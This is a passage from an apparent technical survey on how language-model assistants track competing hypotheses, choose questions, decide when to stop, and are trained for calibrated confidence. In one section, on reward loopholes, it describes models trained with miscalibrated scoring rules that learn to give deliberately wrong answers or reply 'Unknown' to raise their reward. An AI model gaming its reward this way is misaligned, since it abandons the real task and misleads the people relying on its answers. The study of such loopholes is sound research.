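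The model may trust the note even when it is wrong. *Beyond Memory* stresses checking inferred faults, since an agent can find where a problem is and still be wrong about what kind of problem it is. An assistant should therefore keep what the user reported separate from what it inferred. GroundWork also marks a stored result as out of date when someone changes the evidence behind it, and lets the model change the argument only with a person's approval. Asking for approval at every turn would be too slow in an ordinary conversation, but a program could still reject a change that cites no evidence.

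### Letting a program do the arithmetic

In the most developed systems, the language model rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and an ordinary program updates the hypotheses' weights. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) has the model list the points on which a case could vary, such as whether a patient's headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. The model then labels each possible answer to a question as likely, neutral or unlikely under each option. The program turns the labels into numbers, applies Bayes' rule and selects the next question. If the remaining questions seem unlikely to settle the case in the time left, the program prompts the model for another point of variation and new questions about it.

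With Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, BALAR correctly diagnosed 73.6% of 140 patient cases, compared with about 56% for the strongest competing method. The same model got 83.6% when it was given all the facts at once. However, the 73.6% is for the best of several settings, and the researchers picked that setting using the same cases. When they chose the settings on separate cases, BALAR led in four of six comparisons across two models and three kinds of task.

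Being able to extend the list seems to improve accuracy. In a version limited to ten questions, accuracy was 67.9% with this ability and 58.6% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true difference could be much smaller. The extension also supplies new questions, which may account for part of the gain.

Marozzo and Liò use a similar division of labour but limit how far one answer can move the weights. Their program reduces large differences between likelihoods before multiplying, and it leaves the weights unchanged when the user doesn't know the answer. If the checkout assistant had taken the square root of each likelihood, the news about older versions would have reduced the release's weight from 0.42 to 0.20 instead of 0.08. This protects against a single bad estimate, but it also makes good evidence count for less. The participants in the graffiti study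 already moved too little from 50%, so designers should check whether a model overreacts before they limit its updates.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) adapts *sequential Monte Carlo*, a statistical method that represents uncertainty with a set of weighted guesses, or *particles*. Here each particle is a rule in plain language, such as "the label is 1 if the digits add up to an even number". The program raises the weight of rules that predict the examples well. When a few rules hold most of the weight, it replaces weak rules with copies of strong ones and has a model vary the copies.

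For classification tasks, the program gives a rule a likelihood of 0.95 for each correct prediction and 0.05 for each wrong one, so each extra mistake makes the rule 19 times less probable, and three make it 6,859 times less probable. One rule could therefore get nearly all the weight after a few examples. To prevent this, the method at first divides the log-likelihoods by 10, which reduces the ratio for three mistakes to about 2.4, and then restores the full differences as training continues.

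On the digit-sum puzzle, the weighted rules reached 100% accuracy. Five rules from separate runs of an earlier method averaged 67.2% when they voted with equal weight, because the wrong rules outvoted the right ones. Choosing the best of the five with hindsight also gave 100%, so the right rule was often available, and the weights identified it.

This method had labelled examples, which let the program measure how well each rule predicted. In a conversation, nobody supplies correct answers, so the weights depend on the model's judgment. Replacing weak entries with copies of strong ones would also be risky in a short ledger, because a weak entry can gain support later. The database was the weakest of the three named causes after the second message, but it was in second place after the third.

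A program can also use a tree instead of a flat list. *Analytica* (Cheng, Richardson and Chin, 2026) breaks a forecast into a tree of smaller claims, has agents research and score the lowest ones, and combines the scores with weighted sums. This improved accuracy by about 16% on average across 736 forecasting problems. A tree partly answers van Gelder's complaint that ACH has no good place for evidence about a broad explanation. It is also easy to correct, because if a user changes one claim, the program recalculates only the parts that depend on it. A ledger could do the same when the shop owner takes back an earlier statement.

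### Murder mysteries

*Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) tests whether criminal investigators' techniques help language models find the culprit in a story. Its framework, PRISM, filters the information in the story and then organises the hypotheses. The researchers tried PRISM with 10 models, large and small, on murder mysteries from a test called MuSR. It did better than general-purpose reasoning strategies with every model.

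Organising the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the full method's improvement over filtering alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that telling a model what to analyse works better than having it try more lines of reasoning.

The puzzles suit this approach unusually well. According to *MuSR* (2023), the murderer is always the suspect who has a means, a motive and an opportunity, and the stories also contain suspicious details that don't affect the answer. The suspects are known from the start, so the model never has to think of a new hypothesis or use a catch-all. The evidence also arrives all at once. PRISM's success is good evidence that a suitable structure helps a model weigh a fixed list, but it doesn't show that the model could build the list or maintain it through a conversation.

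### Open-ended hypothesis lists

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested how well models build a list of hypotheses. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, IT failures and accident investigations. They removed the conclusions from finished expert reports and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts.

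Such a case can have several good answers, so the researchers compared the models' lists in pairs. A language model was given the facts and two lists, and picked the better list on criteria such as grounding in the facts, breadth and usefulness for further investigation. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, in case it favoured whichever list came first. A win counted as 1 or 0.75, depending on its size, and a tie as 0.5. The researchers then converted the results into chess-style ratings. Scoring each list separately from 1 to 5 hardly distinguished the models, since all of them averaged at least 4.

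The judge's overall ranking was very close to the human experts' ranking, though they agreed much less about biomedicine. The hypotheses from the experts' own reports came fourth, behind those of three models. But the ratings measure how good a list looks, not whether it contains the true cause.

Zhong and colleagues also let each model choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and building a timeline. The average rating was 1,501 both with and without the techniques. The table shows six of the models. Models had to submit a single hypothesis in biomedicine, machine learning and social science, but could submit several in the other three fields.

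| Model | Rating without techniques | Rating with techniques | Change where one hypothesis was required | Change where several were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,308 | 1,396 | +33 | +144 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,578 | 1,598 | −34 | +72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,623 | 1,629 | −11 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,645 | 1,652 | +4 | +11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,537 | 1,493 | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,643 | 1,586 | −101 | −15 |
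| Average of all 15 models | 1,501 | 1,501 | −25 | +25 |

With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models improved where they could submit several hypotheses, but 12 of the 15 got worse where they had to submit one. Methods for comparing alternatives may be less useful when the task calls for one well-developed idea. But the fields also differ in other ways, since explaining an outage is a different job from proposing a scientific study. And because the models chose their own techniques, the results don't show what ACH does by itself.

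When Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' working, they noticed another problem, which they call *candidate compression*. The models found several plausible explanations during the analysis but left most of them out of the final submission. An assistant that passes only its conclusion from one step to the next could make the same mistake, so each step should receive the whole list of hypotheses.

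### Checking that the list affects the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses its ledger by changing the ledger and seeing whether the answer changes. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes such a test for checklists and similar structures. The model reads a problem and writes a checklist. The researchers then edit the checklist so that it implies a different answer, leave the problem unchanged, and ask the model to decide. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably working from the problem and ignoring the checklist. *RFEval* (2026) applies a similar idea to written reasoning. It inserts reasoning that points to a different answer and checks whether the model's position changes. It also requires the reasoning and the answer to agree.

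Suppose a tester edits the checkout ledger after the third message so that it lists no failures on older versions and gives the release a weight of 0.80. If the assistant still doubts the release, it may be ignoring the ledger, or it may have reread the conversation and noticed the error, as a good assistant should. A clearer test would remove the conversation and leave only the ledger, or change something the conversation doesn't settle, such as the starting weights.

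Designers can also decide how far the ledger determines the answer. BALAR gives the model the most probable combination of facts along with the whole conversation, so the model can overrule the calculation. Marozzo and Liò go further and have one part of their system diagnose the fault without seeing the hypotheses or weights. If its diagnosis differs from that of the part that maintains the list, the assistant looks for a question that would distinguish between the two. A program that always announced the entry with the highest weight would let the ledger determine the answer completely, but a single bad likelihood could then produce a wrong diagnosis that nothing would catch.

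## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

A list of hypotheses helps an assistant choose its next question, because the answer to a good question depends on which hypothesis is true. The assistant can also use the list to decide when to stop asking, if it knows how much of a burden another question would be and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Programs that calculate what to ask and when to stop have improved language models' results in guessing games and simulated tasks. However, the calculations rely on probabilities that models often estimate badly.

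### What a question can tell

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a list of explanations. The formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. The unit is the *bit*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally probable explanations have 2 bits, and a single certain explanation has 0. After the shop owner's second message, the checkout list has an entropy of 1.80 bits.

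The *expected information gain* of a question is how much its answer would reduce the entropy on average. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Suppose the assistant considers asking, "Did it start after Tuesday's release?" A yes is very likely if the release is at fault, but would be a coincidence if the database or the payment provider is at fault.

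| Explanation | Probability now | Chance of a yes | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database contention | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Payment provider | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Faulty release | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Something else | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.80 | | 0.89 | 1.64 |

The overall chance of a yes is 0.45, so the average entropy after the answer is 0.45 × 0.89 + 0.55 × 1.64, or 1.30 bits. The expected gain is therefore half a bit. Asking whether older versions of the app fail too, as the assistant did in the ledger example, has almost exactly the same expected gain.

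This figure also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true explanation were already known. For the question about Tuesday, this is 0.99 − 0.50. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be much easier to predict once the true explanation is known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer would be hard to predict even for someone who knew who the person was.

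### The stopping rule

The assistant should keep asking while an answer is expected to reduce the loss by more than the question adds. Suppose a wrong repair loses the shop 10 units in sales and wasted work, and each question adds a loss of 1 in time and patience. If the assistant acts now, it will undo the release and be wrong 58% of the time, so the expected loss is 5.8.

If the assistant asks about Tuesday first and hears yes, it will undo the release, with an expected loss of 1.6. If it hears no, it will turn to the payment provider, with an expected loss of 5.4. The average is 0.45 × 1.6 + 0.55 × 5.4, or 3.7. Asking reduces the expected loss by 2.1 and adds a loss of 1 for the question itself, so the assistant should ask.

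After a yes, another question would have to remove nearly two thirds of the remaining error to be worth asking, so the assistant should usually name the release and stop. After a no, another question could remove much more error, and one that separates the payment provider from the database is probably worth asking.

A fixed confidence threshold ignores the stakes. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant would stop at 0.84 even if a wrong repair meant a loss of 100. The expected loss from stopping would then be 16, so a question that itself meant a loss of 1 would be worth asking if it reduced the expected loss by more than that.

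Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this rule into an assistant in *Value of Information*. At each turn, the model proposes a few questions, simulates the possible answers and estimates how much each question would improve its decision. It subtracts a penalty for asking, then asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is above zero. The researchers tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

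The method is described as free of parameters, but somebody still has to say what a question and a wrong answer cost. A shop owner could at least estimate those costs, while few could name the right confidence threshold. The method also looks only one question ahead, so the assistant would stop too soon if two questions were valuable together but neither alone would change the repair.

### Informative questions with little value

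Information gain counts all uncertainty equally, but the owner cares only about uncertainty that affects what to do. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.01, taken from the catch-all, to the possibility that an intruder has planted code on the payment page, and that finding the code today would prevent 1,000 units of harm. Even a perfect check of the page would reduce the list's entropy by only 0.08 bits, about a sixth of the reduction from the question about Tuesday. But it would prevent 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm on average, nearly five times as much as that question. An assistant that ranked its questions by information gain would therefore put off checking the payment page, even though that check is the most valuable.

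A question can also be informative without affecting the decision. Once the assistant is sure that the release is at fault, asking which of two equally probable bugs it contains would yield a full bit of information. But the owner would undo the release either way, so the engineers can identify the bug later.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called REVOIR, which keeps a weighted list of what the user might want and asks a question only if that seems better than acting at once. REVOIR did better than an approach based on information gain, and asked fewer questions. On planning household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant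 that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. A language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show how real people would react to the questions.

REVOIR also accounts for users' ability to correct mistakes. When corrections took little effort, it often found that acting and waiting for a complaint was as good as asking. In the checkout case, undoing the release is also a test, and doing it without asking could be as good as asking if it is quick and harmless.

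Researchers can also use decision value to grade an assistant's questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each test case into an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The grades then don't depend on people's opinions about which questions were worth asking.

### Whether models know what to ask

Without such help, earlier models were often poor at spotting what they needed to know. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that lacked one necessary fact and had them choose the right question from a list. In a simple example, the model must work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, so it should ask how many she had at the start.

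The best models tested between June 2024 and March 2025 chose the right question over 90% of the time on school maths, but only 50% of the time on logic puzzles and 47% on planning puzzles. A simple search program scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the planning puzzles, so it was possible to find the right questions.

A model that could solve a problem couldn't necessarily identify what was missing from it. When the researchers counted only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with all the facts, its success at choosing the right question hardly changed. On the planning puzzles, the same restriction raised the best model's score from 47% to 54%.

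QuestBench has the model ask only one question, but a doctor must also decide whether to ask at all. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gave models a patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question about the case. Another model played the patient and answered from the full record. Giving the models the option to ask questions reduced their accuracy by 11.3% on average, compared with answering immediately from the same starting information. In most cases they asked nothing, and when they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked about things that weren't in the record.

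Adding a separate step in which the model rated its confidence before each turn helped considerably. The best version used a five-level scale, required a written reason, and combined three attempts. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on questions from medical exams:

| What the model had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting information only | 46% |
| Starting information and the option to ask | 42% |
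| The same, with the best confidence check | 50% |
| The full record | 56% |

The check recovered roughly half of the loss caused by the missing information. The written reasons seem to have helped mainly by improving the questions rather than the decision about when to ask. In one case, the model wrote that a patient had listed medicines but hadn't mentioned any liver disease or allergies, and then generated a question about signs of liver trouble. An assistant could likewise list the information still missing before it writes a question.

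MediQ's models are old, and its answer options make the task easier than an ordinary consultation. *KnowGuard* (2025) replaces the options with open-ended questions and has the model search a database of medical knowledge for evidence before it decides to abstain.

### Diagnosis with a price on every test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which gathering information costs money. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give one final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the diagnostician asks for, and invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and tests have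 prices from a US health system.

The team also built a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps the three most probable conditions, with probabilities, and updates them after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best separate the leading conditions.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the favourite.
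- **Dr. Stewardship** argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees to ask, test or diagnose, and it diagnoses only if it is certain enough.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
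| GPT-4o with a short prompt | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 with a short prompt | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel with a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel without a budget | 82% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

The panel's main benefit for o3 was lower cost, since the rise in accuracy from 79% to 82% could be due to chance. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the short prompt, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and spent $795.

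The savings are less impressive than they look, because the short prompt never mentioned cost. It told o3 to make sure it asked enough questions and ordered enough tests, so the prompt did little to limit o3's spending. The physicians were also at a disadvantage, because they were generalists facing cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty, and they couldn't use reference sources or consult colleagues. The study included no healthy patients, so it can't show how often the panel would diagnose disease in healthy people.

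Later work suggests a panel is not the best way to get these benefits. According to *GraphDx* (2026), MAI-DxO did badly with the smaller Llama 3.3 model and on real clinical notes. On those notes, with DeepSeek-V3, its tests cost $1,497, compared with $340 for a system that weighs each test's usefulness against its price. *CDPR* (2026) found that training a single model by reinforcement learning worked better than having several models deliberate. Each round of discussion tended to produce requests for more confirmatory tests. An assistant with a "challenger" role therefore also needs a rule for when to stop deliberating.

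In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's medical conversation system AMIE took histories by text chat from patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. Its differential diagnoses were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, although it had no access to medical records.

In the pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE and primary care physicians interviewed actors playing patients. When the interviews were by text, an automated scorer gave AMIE 78% for history taking and the physicians 58%. Over an audio link, both scored 78%. Much of AMIE's advantage by text may therefore have come from the physicians' difficulty with typing, not from better questions.

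### When the model's probabilities are wrong

The main objection to calculating a question's value is that the result depends on likelihoods, which language models estimate unreliably. In the checkout example, suppose the chance of a yes to the question about Tuesday is really 0.3 under the database and payment provider hypotheses and 0.7 under the release hypothesis, instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The question would then save only 0.7 units and no longer be worth asking.

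Overconfidence is especially dangerous for the stopping rule. If an assistant gives the release a probability of 0.84 when such diagnoses are right only 60% of the time, it will estimate the expected loss at 1.6 instead of 4. It may then stop even though a good question is available. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models tended to overreact as evidence accumulated, giving more extreme probabilities than Bayes' rule justified.

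Choudhury and colleagues showed how much this matters by changing one part of their system at a time. Their method, BED-LLM, plays 20 Questions by having the model propose possible answers and candidate questions, while a program calculates the expected information gain. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks whatever it likes | 45% | 45% | 34% |
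| The model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The program picks, using the model's unfiltered guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| The program picks, using the model's estimates of how each reply would change its beliefs | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| Full BED-LLM method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

With unfiltered guesses, using the formula gave worse results on animals and things than using no formula. GPT-4o often proposed answers that contradicted what it had already learned, and it became too confident in a few of them. The full method therefore checks every guess against all earlier replies, discards any guess that conflicts with them, and gives the rest equal weight. The only probabilities it takes from the model are estimates of how likely each reply would be if a given guess were right. These are apparently easier for models to estimate than how likely each guess is after a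 reply. The method still worked when a different model answered the questions.

Discarding guesses is safer in a game than in a conversation about a fault. A shop owner may misremember when the trouble began, and an assistant that discards every explanation an answer contradicts would then discard the true one. The assistant should instead treat contradicted explanations as less likely.

Other corrections aim at particular errors. *BayesPath* (2026), which concerns the reading of tissue slides, identifies three:

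- Models prefer certain answers whatever the input is. Researchers can measure this preference and remove it without labelled examples.
- Related observations count as if they were independent. Reducing the influence of each one limits the double counting.
- Models regularly confuse certain diagnoses. Comparing several sources can reveal these confusions even when nobody knows the correct answers.

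*BayesPath* combines all three corrections in its likelihoods. A general assistant could take the simpler precaution of repeating the calculation with weaker likelihoods, as in the example about Tuesday. If the best question stays the same, the exact numbers don't matter much.

### Training a model to ask and to stop

Developers can also train these skills into the model, which avoids running many simulations at every turn. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) used expected information gain to select good training questions for 20 Questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small Llama model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. The model learned to decode hidden circuits, recommend films and guess words.

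The model went from solving none of the circuits to solving 93%. Copying the program's questions was enough, because the answers were themselves parts of the solution. On the other puzzles, the model also had to learn to write down the program's beliefs. When it copied only the questions, it recommended the user's best film 8.5% of the time and needed an average of 19.2 attempts to guess a word. Learning to write down the beliefs as well raised the film figure to 34.5% and cut the average number of attempts to 3.4.

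In about 2% of the word games, the model mistakenly crossed the secret word off its written list and then repeated one wrong guess until its attempts ran out. The training examples had never included a wrong list, so the model had not learned to recover from one. The skill also didn't carry over to a puzzle that the model hadn't trained on.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) focused on teaching a model when to stop asking questions. They took simulated doctor-patient conversations and measured how often a separate model made the right diagnosis after each answer. If an answer raised the success rate by at least 50%, the conversation up to that point became an example of when to stop. They then made a matching "continue" example by replacing the last question and answer with a pair that left the success rate below 30%. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision.

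These pairs prevent the model from learning a shortcut. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on ordinary examples, it became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. With the pairs, it tended to stop just after the deciding fact appeared. Training with the pairs also led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions. The advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which were not in the training data, but there the model trained on ordinary examples did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

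Training with written explanations made the model's stopping behaviour steadier and improved the main results. But when tested directly on whether a conversation contained enough information, the model trained with explanations was right 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the one trained on pairs alone. The researchers suspect that the pairs-only model had fitted the familiar kind of case too closely.

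CaRT's model also decides only when to stop, while other models ask the questions and make the diagnosis. If the questions are poor, even a perfectly timed stop won't supply the missing fact. Real records would be a harder test than simulated patients, but they are incomplete. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) describes a benchmark based on 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, in which some tests a model requests have no recorded result.

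A model may also keep searching after recognising that it should stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged that new search results were no help but kept searching. When a program used those judgments to end the search, the average success score rose by 0.026 to 0.097 for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Until training fixes this problem, a developer can have the model judge the evidence and a program decide when to stop.

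## Training a model to give several answers with probabilities

To keep a useful list of hypotheses, a model has to name more than one explanation and give each a calibrated probability. The standard reward for a correct answer does not train either skill. Developers can instead reward calibrated confidence in one answer, reward a whole list of answers, or train the model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. All three methods have worked in tests, mostly with small models, but only the third handles evidence that arrives over several turns.

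### Why rewarding one answer narrows a model

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of checkout complaints like the owner's first two messages. The release is at fault in 42% of them, the payment provider in 28%, the database in 23% and something else in 7%. If the assistant named one cause per complaint, chosen at random in those proportions, it would be right about 31% of the time (0.42² + 0.28² + 0.23²). If it always blamed the release, it would be right 42% of the time and earn more reward. It therefore learns to always blame the release, even though the payment provider is a serious possibility.

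Training can also reduce the variety of a model's responses when several are equally good. If a model already favours one way of solving a problem, it tries that way more often, earns more rewards for it and favours it even more. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observed this effect in a maths model with 7 billion parameters. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the share of difficult test problems it solved in one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. The share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

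Some researchers have taken such falls as evidence that this kind of training adds no new ability. Chen and colleagues disagree, because their model learned to solve some problems that it had previously failed to solve in all 256 attempts. It also lost the ability to solve others, and eventually the losses outnumbered the gains. They attribute this to training on problems that the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost 1. More practice on that problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it still narrows the model's methods. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model did better than the original over 256 attempts on difficult tests.

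*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct solutions before and after training with GRPO, a common form of RLVR. A Qwen 2.5 model's correct solutions became less varied on all three measures of variety in all six maths tests. Such measures can disagree, so developers shouldn't rely on a single score. On one test, a model trained with another method scored 0.99 on one measure but fell below the original model on another.

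Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under certain assumptions, GRPO and two related methods concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one strategy per problem. Developers often try to prevent this by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but the proof shows that this penalty can fail if the best-rewarded strategy is far enough ahead of the others.

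In the checkout example, blaming the release earns 0.14 more reward on average than blaming the payment provider. Suppose the original model blames the release 1.5 times as often as the provider. With the most common kind of penalty, the optimal ratio of release to provider answers after training is 1.5 × e^(0.14/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. That ratio is about 4 if β is 0.14 and about 1,600 if β is 0.02.

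Huang and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which another model proposes several ways to solve each training problem. The model in training tries them all, and an extra term in the reward stops it from relying too heavily on any one. This approach scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher than other training methods on tests of maths, science and coding.

These remedies keep a model's separate attempts varied, mostly on problems with one right answer and several ways to reach it. But the shop owner sees only one reply, so the model also needs to learn to express uncertainty within it.

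### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

R = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true probability p of being correct, the average reward is

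p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. It then earns p² on average. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the most likely answer.

In the checkout example, blaming the release with a confidence of 0.42 earns 0.18 on average, while blaming the payment provider with an honest confidence of 0.28 earns 0.08. Blaming the release with a confidence of 0.90 earns 0.18 − 0.23, or −0.05. The model therefore still names the release, but it no longer gains by overstating its confidence.

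Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They measured *calibration error* by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct.

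| Training | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Correct on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained on maths instead, the calibration error on maths was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward, and accuracy was again almost the same. The improvement came mainly from the reward, because asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

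On unfamiliar tests, the average gap was still 21 percentage points, which is too large for a stopping rule that relies on the stated confidence. The model also gave inconsistent confidences when it answered the same question several times. On unfamiliar questions with only one right answer, its confidences in different answers could add up to more than 1. Each attempt contains one answer and one confidence, so the reward doesn't make the model divide its confidence among rival answers.

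A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. This might help if the reasoning reflects the model's actual uncertainty, but in the maze experiment, a model's preference could settle well before its text showed a choice.

### When a wrong answer pays better

Removing the reward for correctness and keeping only the Brier score would encourage the assistant to give answers that it knows are wrong. An honest confidence of p would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 for blaming the release. An answer that the assistant knows is wrong would earn 0 if given with a confidence of 0, because that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

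A reward for correctness prevents this only if it is large enough relative to the penalty for poor calibration. Doubling the weight of the Brier score changes the average reward for an honest confidence of p to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. The release has a probability of 0.42, so the assistant would again do better to give a deliberately wrong answer.

The *logarithmic score*, another proper scoring rule, has the same weakness. It adds ln q to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. At full weight, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

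Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit these loopholes. They trained a small Qwen model with different rewards on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| Reward | A deliberate error pays better when p is below | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
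|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | Never | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.50 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.65 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | About 0.01 | 63% | 42% | 21% |
| Brier score only | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results closely match the theory. Doubling the weight of the Brier score reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones, where giving up would increase the model's reward the most. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

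But the theory doesn't predict exactly when this will happen. The double-weight reward did almost no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. On that second set, even a reward that gives no incentive to answer wrongly reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%. A developer should therefore check accuracy separately on easy and hard cases, even when the reward is sound in theory.

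Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that favour slight overconfidence or slight underconfidence. Models trained with them mostly erred in the intended direction. Slight underconfidence could make sense where a wrong repair is expensive, though too much would lead to needless questions.

### Rewarding a whole list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write a set number of different answers, K, in one response. The simpler version of their reward counts the correct ones:

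R = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K, where each c is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The second version has the model state a confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier score:

R = (c₁ + … + c_K) − [(q₁ − c₁)² + … + (q_K − c_K)²] / K.

The total reward is the sum of the rewards for correctness minus the average of the calibration penalties. Suppose the model lists tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.4, pneumonia with 0.3 and bronchitis with 0.3, and only pneumonia is correct. It earns 1 for listing pneumonia. The calibration penalties are the squared errors, 0.4² = 0.16, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09, which average about 0.25, so the total reward is about 0.75. If the model had given only tuberculosis, with a confidence of 0.4, it would have earned −0.16.

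By the same algebra as before, an answer with probability p and a stated confidence of p adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the average reward. This increases with p, so the best list contains the K most likely answers, each with its true probability. When K is 1, the formula reduces to p², the average reward in the single-answer method.

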